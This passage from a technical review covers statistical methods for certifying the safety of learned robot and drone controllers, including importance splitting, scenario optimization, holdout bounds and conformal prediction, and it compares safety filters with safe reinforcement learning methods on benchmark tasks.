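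The levels must also reflect how failures happen. Height works well for a drone that sinks gradually but badly for one whose motor can suddenly cut out, because that failure may start high up, before splitting has copied the run. Designers usually choose the levels themselves, although Abate and colleagues report that hpnmg, one of the tools in the ARCH competition, can now derive its measure of closeness to failure automatically.

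### The lane-change benchmark

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies splitting to two self-driving cars on a three-lane road. The cars start in the outer lanes and move into the same gap in the middle lane at the same time, so they would collide if neither detected the other. One car can detect the other once the two are close enough. After a random reaction delay, it calculates the time to collision and returns to its own lane if that time is 10 seconds or less.

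Zaker and colleagues drew six ellipses around each car, from one that fits tightly to one twice that size. A run reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses for that level overlap, and it counts as a collision when the tightest ellipses overlap. They used 100 runs per level, repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives the size of the awareness zone relative to the tightest ellipse.

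| Size of awareness zone | Collisions per million, splitting | Collisions per million, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 191 | 180 |
| 1.6275 | 86 | 79 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 | 0 |

Enlarging the zone by 10% reduced the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. Abate and colleagues added the scenario to the 2025 ARCH competition report with the same results, and took the estimate of about 5 in 10 million as a sign of the method's precision.

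The two methods agree well where ordinary sampling found collisions, which is good evidence that splitting works for this model at those probabilities. The smaller estimates have no such check and may be inaccurate even though they are nonzero. Zaker and colleagues report the mean of the 100 repetitions but not their spread.

These estimates call for caution. The ordinary estimates of 180 and 79 in a million look like counts from a million runs. If the third setting also had a million runs, the splitting estimate implies about 7.6 expected collisions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either ordinary sampling used fewer runs there or the splitting estimate is too high.

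The levels are also poorly placed for the larger awareness zones. With a zone of 1.7375, the cars are still unaware of each other when they reach the ellipses of sizes 2 and 1.8, so nearly every run should pass those levels. Almost all of the reduction in probability to 0.54 in a million must then come from the remaining four levels, an average factor of about 0.027 per level. Typically, fewer than three of the 100 runs would pass each of these levels, and if none passes, the estimate for that repetition is zero. More levels between sizes 1.8 and 1, or more runs at each, would make the result more reliable.

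### Testing a robot that rarely fails

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to measure improvements in a policy for a simulated Go2 robot. At each step, the simulator puts a bump or hollow in the robot's way, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. The robot fails if it falls, hits something hard with its body or thigh, gets stuck, or does not reach the end of the terrain within 30 steps, so the failure rate includes some runs that are merely slow.

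He and colleagues trained a network on earlier runs to score how risky each piece of terrain is for the robot in its current state. The proposal distribution favours high-scoring terrain, with 1% uniform sampling mixed in. It returns to fully uniform when no score is high enough or when the run's accumulated weight no longer permits biased sampling.

The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 in 10,000 for the final system, which switches to a specially trained policy when the predicted risk is high. Each estimate used about 120,000 runs. With ordinary sampling, the original policy would fail about once in 2,800 runs, or about 43 times in the whole test. With importance sampling, it failed at least 681 times, since a paired comparison found 681 runs in which only the original policy failed. In another 335 runs, only the final system failed.

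Because the weights vary, observing sixteen times as many failures does not provide sixteen times as much information. The 1% uniform share caps the weight of each step at 100, but over 30 steps the cap grows to 100³⁰, which is too large to be useful. A defensive mixture over complete episodes would avoid this by running some whole episodes with uniform terrain, so that the cap of 1/(1 − α) would apply to the weight of the entire episode.

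The same network also selects the training terrain and determines when the specially trained policy takes over. If it wrongly scores some dangerous terrain as safe, the robot gets little practice there, the original policy stays in control, and the evaluation rarely samples it. Uniform sampling still reaches such terrain occasionally, so the estimate remains correct on average, but a single test could easily miss the failures. A second proposal distribution that did not depend on the network would be a useful check.

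He and colleagues also made 50 importance-sampled trials with a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, with an effective sample size of 12.4. They estimated the final system's failure rate at 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. They obtained the interval by *bootstrapping*, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the trials. Fifty ordinary trials without a failure would give a higher upper limit, 7.1%, at the same confidence. However, the bootstrap interval is not a certificate, because bootstrapping has no guarantee for so small a sample and cannot account for kinds of failure that never occurred in the trials.

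## Certificates calibrated on sampled data

The tests in the last two sections evaluate a finished policy. Designers can also use sampled runs earlier, to choose a safe region, a filter's margin or a controller's settings. Because the choice is fitted to those samples, seeing no failures on them can be weaker evidence of safety than seeing none on new samples. The scenario approach and conformal prediction account for this fitting, while the holdout method tests the choice on new samples.

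### The scenario approach

Suppose gusts push the drone below its cruising height, and a designer wants the lowest cruising height that keeps it at least one metre above the ground in all but a share ε of episodes. The designer does not know the distribution of the gusts. The *scenario approach* samples n episodes independently and replaces the chance constraint on height above the ground with n ordinary constraints, one per episode. The designer finds the lowest cruising height that would have been safe in every sampled episode, then bounds the probability that it will be unsafe in a new one.

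Suppose the designer calibrates a single setting, the cruising height, and the depth of a dip does not depend on that height. The designer records the deepest dip in each of n episodes and sets the cruising height to one metre plus the largest of these dips. Let D be the depth that the deepest dip exceeds in exactly a share ε of all possible episodes. The chosen height has a risk above ε only if all n sampled dips were shallower than D, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for a clean test record, so 299 episodes are again enough for ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence.

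Extra settings let the choice fit the samples more closely. If the problem is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable, then at most m samples determine the best values of m settings. Removing any other sample would leave the choice unchanged. A new sample can violate the choice only if it would itself be decisive among the n + 1, so the risk is on average at most m/(n + 1). For a stated confidence, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use this sufficient number of samples:

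n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and one setting, this is 20 × (6.91 + 1) = 158.2, which they round to 158. Ten settings would need 339 samples. The formula is convenient but loose, since the exact condition for one setting, (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, requires only 66.

One extreme gust in the sampled episodes can force up the cruising height for every flight, so the designer may decide in advance to discard the k worst episodes. When only one setting is tuned, the guarantee is then the exact binomial bound with the discarded episodes counted as failures. Discarding one episode therefore raises the number of episodes needed from 299 to 473.

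### Nonconvex problems and the holdout method

In a nonconvex problem, the number of settings no longer limits how many samples are decisive. Suppose a designer draws a flexible curve around the end points of n flights, making the enclosed region as small as possible. The curve may bend to touch nearly every point, and the fact that it contains them all is then only weak evidence that the next flight will end inside it.

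One remedy, *wait-and-judge*, solves the problem first and then computes a bound from the number of decisive samples. Finding them requires solving the problem again without each sample in turn. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends a simpler procedure, the *holdout method*. It fits the region to some of the samples, then leaves the region unchanged and applies the exact binomial bound to the number of fresh samples that fall outside it. This works for any kind of region, including one defined by a neural network.

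They compared the two methods by estimating where a chaotic oscillator could be at a fixed later time, using 3,000 sampled runs and β = 10⁻⁹. Wait-and-judge took about 22 minutes and gave ε = 0.035. The holdout method, with half the runs for fitting and half for testing, took 10 to 15 seconds and gave ε = 0.018. This was the best result from nine ways of dividing the runs, and choosing it afterward raises the chance of error only to nine in a billion. Using too few runs for either fitting or testing weakens the guarantee. A region fitted to 10 runs was too small and had a bound of 0.776, while a region fitted to 2,990 runs had a bound of 0.874 because only 10 runs remained to test it.

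These figures bound the probability of ending outside the region at one moment, which is not p. For a simpler system, the researchers also estimated a tube of states over time and counted the runs that left it at any step. Of 1,500 test runs, 138 left the tube, which gave ε = 0.144. If such a tube lies within the safe set, its ε also bounds p.

Researchers can use samples to choose a controller in the same way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) start with a working controller and add random deviations to its actions. They widen the range of deviations until a sampled run breaks the safety rule, and keep the last range that passed. An RL agent then learns which deviations within that range improve performance. The researchers test the trained agent on new runs, and if none breaks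 the rule, the usual bound for violation-free samples applies.

The final test is essential because random deviations largely cancel out, but learned deviations may not. Over 100 steps, deviations drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 typically add up to about 6 in either direction, while those of an agent that always chooses 1 add up to 100.

### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* calculates a limit that a new measurement is unlikely to exceed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in control. In the *split* version, the designer fits a model or chooses a policy with one set of data and computes the limit from another, the *calibration set*. Each calibration run gets a score, such as the size of a prediction error or the depth of a dip.

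Suppose the deepest dips in ten calibration flights, in centimetres and in order of size, were

3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 21

The designer wants a limit that the next flight exceeds with probability at most ε = 0.2. To find it, the designer takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the limit is the ninth score, 17 cm.

The proof uses only ranks, so it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Ignoring ties, the next flight's dip is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven. It exceeds the ninth smallest of the other ten only if it ranks tenth or eleventh, which has probability 2/11, or 18%. Ten flights are too few for a 5% limit, because the rule then requires an eleventh score. For a risk of ε, the limit is infinite unless there are at least (1 − ε)/ε scores, which is 19 for a 5% risk and 99 for 1%.

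For every rank to be equally likely, the flights must be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent flights with the same policy in the same conditions are exchangeable, but ten summer flights and one winter flight are not. Successive moments of one flight are not exchangeable either, because a gust can last for several of them. Changing the policy also breaks exchangeability. This is a problem for safe RL, where the data for a safety filter often come from an earlier policy.

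### Average coverage and one calibration set

The 18% in the example is an average over the next flight and over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The designer has only one of these sets, and the limit it gives may be much worse than average. The *coverage* of a limit is the share of future flights that stay within it. Lindemann and colleagues explain that, for continuous scores, coverage follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With ten calibration flights and the ninth score, the mean coverage is 82%, but 38% of calibration sets give a limit with less than 80% coverage, and 5% give one with less than 61%.

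A basic conformal guarantee combines the risk in a future flight and the risk of unlucky data into one probability, so it is not a certificate in the sense used so far. To separate the two risks, the designer uses a higher score as the limit. With 1,000 scores and a 5% risk, the basic rule uses the 951st smallest score. To be 95% confident that the chosen limit covers at least 95% of flights, the designer must use the 962nd. A simpler correction that Lindemann and colleagues give, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses the 990th.

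Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, show how far the two kinds of guarantee can differ in practice. They adjusted an estimated region with 1,047 samples and ε = 0.05. The basic conformal rule left the 51 highest scores outside the region, while the scenario approach, with β = 10⁻⁹, discarded only 6. The region's volume, initially about 19.5, shrank by 3.2 under the conformal rule and by 0.2 under the scenario approach. The 95% guarantee for the smaller, conformal region holds only on average.

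They also prove that the two methods give identical regions when their parameters make both leave out the same number of samples. For a region that is already good, they recommend the holdout method, which measures the region's risk without changing it.

### From one step to a whole episode

A filter's margin usually has to cover the model's error at one step, whereas p concerns every step. Suppose a filter enforces 8 constraints over 250 steps and the designer allows a total risk of 5%. A union bound divides this risk among 2,000 conditions, which leaves 0.000025 for each. The calibration set must then contain at least

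(1 − 0.000025)/0.000025 = 39,999 scores

Even with 39,999 errors, the margin is the largest of them. Kushwaha and Biron, whose quadrotor filters appeared in the benchmark section, found that their calibration sets were too small on all six safe-control-gym tasks, so the margin would have had to be infinite. Collecting 160 episodes of 250 steps would supply 40,000 errors, but errors within an episode are related, so the ranking argument does not apply to them.

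The designer can avoid the union bound by giving each episode a single score, such as its largest error over all steps and constraints. Nineteen episodes are then enough for an average risk of 5%, and 59 for a 5% risk at 95% confidence. However, one limit must cover the worst step of the worst constraint, so it may be needlessly strict elsewhere. The calibration episodes must come from the closed loop that the designer will deploy, including the margin, because changing the margin changes how the robot moves and therefore which errors the model makes.

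### Verifying learned reachable sets

For cars that must not collide, the *backward reachable tube* is the set of starting states from which a collision within the horizon is unavoidable. Every state outside it is safe with the right controls. The work of computing the tube on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) instead trains a neural network to solve the underlying equation. The network gives each state a safety score and supplies a policy, but it may score some unsafe states as safe.

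In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) introduced a correction that uses the scenario approach. They simulate the network's policy from sampled states, find the highest score among those that turn out to be unsafe, and accept only states that score higher. A single badly misjudged state can therefore remove a large part of the safe set.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some failures. They sample states from a candidate safe set, count the k that fail in simulation, and use the binomial formula to compute ε, the permitted share of unsafe states. Their main example has nine state variables and models three cars that travel at constant speed and can only steer. With about 3.7 million samples and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the largest set without failures had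 a volume of 0.56 and ε = 0.00001. A set with a volume of 0.81 had 731 failures and ε = 0.00026. Lin and Bansal describe this as a small decrease in safety, from 99.999% to 99.974%, but ε is 26 times as large.

These simulations have no gusts or other disturbances, so the starting state is the only source of randomness. The bound is an average over the starting states in the set, and a starting state that leads to failure once will do so every time.

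Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, penalizing it much less for labeling a safe state unsafe than for labeling an unsafe state safe. At ε = 0.0001, this enlarged the safe set for the cars by only 2.3%. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network yielded no safe set at that risk level, while the retrained one yielded a set with a volume of 0.19.

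In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal also derive the same binomial formula from conformal prediction, but Dietrich and colleagues point out an error in that derivation. Conformal prediction requires the designer to fix the error rate in advance, but Lin and Bansal calculated it from the observed number of failures. A valid version must hold for every possible number of failures at once, which loosens the bound. On the oscillator with 1,500 samples, the valid version gave an average bound of 0.028, compared with 0.023 for the holdout method.

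The error does not undermine the figures for the cars. For a set chosen before sampling, the binomial formula is the holdout bound. Comparing many candidate sets on the same data would normally require a correction, but with β = 10⁻¹⁶, a million candidates would leave a total error probability of only 10⁻¹⁰.

### Local checks during flight

A certificate for the whole state space often excludes safe states near its boundary. The framework that Smith and colleagues published in March 2026 is designed to recover some of them while a drone is flying. To build a cautious global set, the researchers first sample 158 pairs of nearby starts and record how far the two trajectories in each pair drift apart. They then simulate the learned policy from points on a grid and subtract an allowance for this drift from its safety margins. The global set contains the points from which the policy still reaches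 its target safely.

When the drone is outside this set, its computer draws a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates the learned policy from 158 random states in the ball. If any run fails, the computer shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and samples again. It accepts the ball once every run in a batch succeeds. If the drone is inside the accepted ball, the learned policy flies it. Otherwise a model-based planner steers it towards a certified region, but without a guarantee.

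Smith and colleagues leave certifying the whole procedure, including the repeated attempts, to future work. A union bound would cover the attempts. If more than 10% of the states in a ball are unsafe, a batch of 158 succeeds with probability below 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 in 100 million, so the chance of accepting such a ball in 1,000 attempts would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The global set has a more serious gap. Its 158 samples bound the drift at each time step separately, with a 10% risk for each, but the certificate relies on the bounds for all steps at once. Treating the bounds for 30 steps as 30 settings in the scenario formula would require 739 samples.

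Both bounds also apply to states drawn at random from the sampled regions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the states a drone reaches in flight have a different distribution, so the certificates guide the choice between controllers but do not bound p. In simulated races against another drone from 500 starts, the framework still overtook safely more often than any of the alternatives, which included planners and RL policies with barrier filters. It is not yet fast enough for real flight, because an average decision took 126 milliseconds and the controls update every 100 milliseconds.

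### The cost of geometric accuracy

A region can contain 99.9% of the states a system will reach and still miss some that are far from it, perhaps on the other side of an obstacle. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples are necessary for every reachable state to lie within a distance r of the estimated region.

Let the system have d state variables, and let its starting states fill the same volume as a ball of radius R. Over a time T, two nearby trajectories can separate by a factor of up to e^(LT), where L limits how quickly the dynamics change from one state to another. A ball of radius r at the end may therefore come from a ball e^(LT) times smaller at the start. The chance that a random start lands in that smaller ball is of order (r/(e^(LT) R))ᵈ, so the number of samples needed to find it is of order

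(e^(LT) R/r)ᵈ

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that this many samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, to come within r of every reachable state. The starting set must have no thin spikes, and every part of it must have some minimum chance of being sampled. They also proved a lower bound that grows at the same rate. With fewer independent samples than this bound, every method fails on at least one system that meets their conditions. For R/r = 10, LT = 1 and a 5% chance of error, the lower bound is 213 samples with two state variables and 7.3 million with six. Doubling the time horizon would multiply the six-variable figure by about 400.

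The lower bound does not cover methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, one such method needed fewer samples, but the number still grew steeply with the dimension.

None of this contradicts the holdout bound, which concerns only probability. 299 clean runs certify a risk of at most 1%, however many state variables the system has. A designer needs geometric accuracy when future starting states may come from a different distribution or when an opponent can choose them.

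Dietrich and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about turning a small probability into a certainty. If a safety margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and is negative in 1% of a ball of radius 1, the worst violation can be 0.1 with two state variables and 0.46 with six. Ruling out violations above a given size takes exponentially more samples as state variables are added.

### A calibrated margin on trained policies

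Kushwaha and Biron measured how changing the policy affects the coverage of a calibrated margin. Their filter predicts the next state with a linear model, fitted to recorded transitions after adding functions of the state. To allow for the model's errors, it keeps a margin that covered 95% of them on held-out episodes of the policy that collected the data. On fresh episodes of that policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of the errors. Coverage was much lower on the policies that RL later trained, and was 3% for one quadrotor policy.

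The cause was too little variation in the data-collecting policy's actions. Kushwaha and Biron recorded data from a trained policy with only slight random noise added to its actions, so the state accounted for about 97% of the variation in those actions. A model fitted to such data cannot separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which it was taken.

A model can fit the recorded data and still be wrong about what an action does. Suppose a drone's thrust correction u is always half its height error e, and the correction changes the drone's vertical speed by 2u. In the recorded data, the change in speed always equals e. The formula 2e − 2u fits these data as well as 2u does, but it reverses the effect of thrust. The mistake appears only when a new policy chooses a different thrust for the same height error.

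Something close to this happened with the three-dimensional quadrotor. The model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so one had the wrong sign. Coverage also fell as policies' actions moved further from those of the policy that collected the data, with rank correlations of −0.90 and −0.80 on the two tasks where the researchers report them.

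They tried three remedies on the tasks of holding a quadrotor steady:

- **More varied actions.** They collected new data with action noise of 0.3 instead of 0.02 and refitted the model. In three dimensions, the motor errors shrank to between −25% and +12%. For the policies furthest from the collecting one, coverage rose from 17–52% to 83–98%.
- **Recalibration alone.** They kept the faulty model and recomputed the margin on a distant policy's own episodes. This restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times larger.
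- **The new policy's own data.** They fitted the model to episodes of the distant policy, which gave 96% coverage on that policy's held-out episodes.

Recalibration measured the model's errors correctly but did not reduce them. On one task, the largest correction the motors could make in a step was 0.71 times the new margin for the altitude limits. When the margin exceeds the largest possible correction, a filter often has no action that meets its condition. More varied actions corrected the model, and the margins shrank in two dimensions.

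The researchers then refitted all the models with the stronger noise and two smaller corrections to the data processing. The table shows the coverage of the trained policies before and after these changes. The target is 95%.

| Task | Weak noise: median | Weak noise: lowest | Strong noise: median | Strong noise: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hold steady | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
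| Quadrotor 3D, hold steady | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor 3D, follow a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker, speed limit | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 18% | Below 1% | 53% | 2% |

The two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, improved but stayed far below the target. Kushwaha and Biron suggest that the linear model cannot represent the forces when a foot hits the ground.

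Low coverage does not always make a policy unsafe, because an error larger than the margin matters only when the filter's condition has little room to spare. Under the main filtered method with refitted models, the condition had little room to spare on at most 3% of steps for the quadrotors, 69% for Walker and 99% for HalfCheetah. Coverage on those steps was at least 92% for every robot, but the condition still failed on at most 0.1% of all steps for the quadrotors, 1.9% for Walker and 4.8% for HalfCheetah.

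### Adaptive margins

For the running robots, Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin throughout training, using a rule from *adaptive conformal inference*. If the model's error exceeds the margin, the margin grows by 0.95γ, where γ is a small step size. Otherwise, it shrinks by 0.05γ. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of errors exceed the margin.

This rule has a guarantee that does not need exchangeability. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

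share of errors above the margin = 0.05 + (final margin − initial margin)/(γT)

As long as the margin stays within fixed bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, however the policy changes. But the guarantee is informative only over long runs and gives almost no information about a single episode. Kushwaha and Biron used γ = 0.00005. Over a million training steps, γT is 50, so a change of 0.5 in the margin shifts the share by only one percentage point. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, γT is 0.05, so a change of just 0.01 shifts it by 20 points.

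Even an exact 5% share would not bound p usefully, because the 50 uncovered errors it allows in 1,000 steps could all occur when the robot is closest to its limit. The margin also depends on the policy at the time, so the researchers freeze the margin after training. The long-run guarantee does not apply after that point.

Compared with keeping the original margin fixed, the adjustment still cut the share of steps over the speed limit from 31.9% to 2.4% for Walker and from 72.3% to 0.0% for HalfCheetah. But when the researchers tested the frozen margins on whole episodes, about 80% of Walker's episodes and 28% of HalfCheetah's contained at least one violation. They therefore base their certificates on fresh episodes of the finished closed loop, using the fixed-sequence tests described earlier.

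## Safe learning and safety filters compared on the same tasks

Designers can try to keep a learning robot safe by penalizing violations, adding a safety filter, or using a controller built from a model. To choose among these, they need tests on the same tasks with the same limits. Few studies provide such tests, and many of those report the share of time or steps in violation rather than the share of failed episodes. When a study reports no violations, the exact binomial bound gives an upper confidence limit on the probability of a violation.

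### An early comparison across the two fields

When Yuan and colleagues introduced safe-control-gym in 2021, they used it to compare methods from control and RL. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they measured how often four methods broke the limits as they gathered data:

- a predictive controller that corrects its model with a Gaussian process
- a barrier-function filter that learns its model's errors
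- PPO, which ignores the limits
- PPO with a "safety layer", a filter that learns from data how actions affect the limits

The two methods that had a model started with one that overestimated the physical parameters by 150%, but they still needed far less data than PPO with the safety layer to reduce their violations. After training, these three methods stayed within the limits about equally well. Plain PPO also improved but did not match the two methods that had a model.

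The predictive controller also learned its main task faster. RL needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the accuracy the controller had before any learning. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the controller's reasonable starting model. They plot violations as a fraction of time and do not say how many test episodes they ran, so their results give no bound on the failure probability p.

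### Methods that are safe by construction

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that are meant to prevent every violation, including those during training. A computer first finds an invariant set that allows for any disturbance within known limits. There are three ways to restrict a learner to actions that keep the system inside it:

- **Action replacement** discards an unsafe action and uses a safe one instead, either chosen at random or supplied by a backup controller.
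- **Action projection** uses the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Most of the barrier filters and predictive filters described earlier work this way.
- **Action masking** lets the policy choose only from the safe actions.

If the model and the disturbance limits are correct, p is zero for all three, so they differ mainly in reward. Krasowski and colleagues tested them on a pendulum and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with five RL algorithms and ten seeds for each.

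Replacement earned the most reward on average. With SAC on the quadrotor, replacement by random safe actions changed 5% of the policy's actions and gave a mean reward of −0.15, while projection changed 52% and gave −0.20. One likely reason is that projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. Penalizing the learner whenever the safety mechanism intervened raised the reward further. With this penalty, both replacement and projection earned more than the average unprotected learner.

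The tests of the finished policies used 30 episodes per method. Having no violations in 30 episodes shows only that p, the probability of a violation in an episode, is at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence. One unprotected learner, a version of PPO that chooses from a fixed list of actions, also had no violations on the quadrotor. The evidence that the protected methods are safer therefore comes from the proof, which depends on the equations and the assumed disturbance limits.

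### Six control tasks with five seeds

The most detailed comparison is the corrected 2026 study by Kushwaha and Biron, which includes six safe-control-gym tasks where a cart-pole or a quadrotor must hold steady or follow a path. They trained SAC and PPO with and without a barrier filter. They also trained two cost-based versions of SAC. One subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, and the other, SAC-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty during training to keep violations to 1% of steps.

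Each method was trained with five seeds, and each trained policy ran for 50 test episodes, for a total of 250 episodes per method and task. The filter covered only some of each system's limits, here called the protected limits. In the table, the first number is the percentage of episodes that broke a protected limit, and the number in brackets is the percentage of steps that broke any limit.

| Task | Filtered SAC | SAC | SAC with penalty | SAC-Lagrangian | Filtered PPO | PPO |
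|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, hold steady | 0 (0) | 32.4 (1.5) | 6.0 (0.5) | 3.6 (0.1) | 0 (0) | 27.6 (1.3) |
| Cart-pole, follow a path | 0 (0) | 58.0 (5.3) | 1.2 (0.0) | 9.6 (0.3) | 0 (0) | 74.4 (8.3) |
| Quadrotor 2D, hold steady | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow a path | 0 (0) | 39.2 (6.3) | 0 (0) | 0.8 (0.0) | 2.8 (2.1) | 40.0 (7.2) |
| Quadrotor 3D, hold steady | 0 (6.3) | 2.8 (7.0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 6.0 (16.2) | 10.4 (12.4) |
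| Quadrotor 3D, follow a path | 0 (12.6) | 2.0 (12.2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 6.0 (23.3) | 6.0 (21.4) |

Filtered SAC broke no protected limit on any task. For each task, this puts an upper bound of 1.2% on the average failure probability of its five policies and 5.8% on that of any single policy. These bounds cover only the protected limits. The same bounds follow from every other zero in the table's episode counts, including the penalty method's zeros on all four quadrotor tasks. Filtered PPO broke protected limits on three tasks, so the filter alone does not explain filtered SAC's record.

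The two cart-pole tasks give the clearest evidence for the filter. SAC-Lagrangian failed in 9 and 24 of 250 episodes, respectively, and the penalty method failed in 15 and 3, while neither filtered learner failed on either task. The cost-based methods' failure rates varied widely between seeds. On path-following, for example, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean failure rate of 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points across seeds.

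SAC-Lagrangian still met its own requirement on these tasks, breaking limits on at most 0.3% of steps against a budget of 1%. But that budget is too loose to give a useful limit on p. Guaranteeing p ≤ 5% in a 250-step episode would need a budget of 0.02% of steps.

The evidence from the three-dimensional quadrotor is much weaker. In those tests, the filter changed at most 0.1% of filtered SAC's actions. Plain SAC broke the protected limit in only 5 of 250 path-following episodes, and filtered SAC never did. If the two methods were equally safe, there would be about a 3% chance that all five failures came from plain SAC.

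The filter also reduced violations during training when it covered all the limits used to count violations. On path-following with the two-dimensional quadrotor, filtered SAC had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the penalty method and 24.5 for SAC-Lagrangian. In three dimensions, filtered SAC had about as many training violations as plain SAC.

### Reward from breaking unprotected limits

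Kushwaha and Biron report that filtered SAC earned more reward than both cost-based methods on the three-dimensional quadrotor. It beat SAC-Lagrangian by 4.5 points when holding steady (95% interval 3.7 to 5.2) and by 8.9 points when following a path (8.5 to 9.3). Intervals from five seeds tend to be too narrow, but the differences are large compared with the variation between seeds.

However, the two methods covered different limits. In the path-following task, the filter protected only the minimum altitude, and the filtered policy broke speed, angle or rotation limits on 12.6% of steps. SAC-Lagrangian's cost function covered every limit, and its policy broke them on 0.0% of steps.

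In another experiment, the researchers kept the filter and added SAC-Lagrangian's adjustable penalty on all the limits, so that both methods had to respect them. Filtered SAC's violations in three dimensions then fell to 0.0% of steps. Its reward fell from 223 to 219 when holding steady and from 213 to 204 when following a path, almost exactly matching SAC-Lagrangian's 218 and 204. Filtered SAC's extra reward had therefore come from breaking limits that the filter did not cover.

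On the cart-pole, the combination was clearly safer than SAC-Lagrangian alone. It had no failures in 250 episodes on either task, which again bounds the average p at 1.2%, while SAC-Lagrangian alone failed in 3.6% and 9.6% of episodes. The combination earned slightly less reward when following a path, 132 compared with 137.

A violation rate of 0.0% of steps is weaker evidence than no failed episodes because the rate is rounded. If episodes last 250 steps, then 250 episodes contain 62,500 steps, and up to 31 violating steps would still round to 0.0%. If each violation occurred in a different episode, 12% of episodes would fail. The study does not report the share of episodes that broke any limit, so it gives no useful bound on p for the full set.

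### How many policies earned a certificate

Kushwaha and Biron then tested each policy individually at a risk level of 5% and 95% confidence. A policy passed if it broke protected limits in at most 8 of 300 fresh episodes. For filtered policies, they tested a sequence of margins using the fixed-sequence procedure described earlier.

All 40 filtered SAC policies and 28 of the 40 filtered PPO policies passed on the six control tasks and two tasks with running robots. Most of the 12 failures were on the three-dimensional quadrotor, where p was about 3%. A policy with p = 3% meets the 5% requirement but passes a 300-episode test only about 45% of the time.

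They also tested 120 policies from plain SAC and the two cost-based methods, first as trained and then with a filter added. For the policies that passed with a filter, the last two columns give the average reward with and without it.

| Learner | Tasks | Passed as trained | Passed with a filter | Reward with the filter | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Cart-pole | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 133 | 138 |
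| SAC | Quadrotor | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 219 | 219 |
| SAC | Running | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 543 | 7,267 |
| SAC with penalty | Cart-pole | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 134 | 134 |
| SAC with penalty | Quadrotor | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 208 | 208 |
| SAC with penalty | Running | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2,337 | 2,720 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Cart-pole | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 133 | 134 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Quadrotor | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 214 | 215 |
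| SAC-Lagrangian | Running | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1,335 | 2,760 |
| All | All | 78 of 120 | 114 of 120 | | |

The filter added 36 certificates. Of these, 16 were on the cart-pole, with almost no loss of reward, which is strong evidence that a filter can make an existing policy safer. Another 17 were for policies that control running robots, and many of these policies passed because the filter slowed the robots down. Plain SAC's filtered running policies had no failures in 2,000 further test episodes, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on their average p, but they earned less than a tenth of the reward they had earned without the filter.

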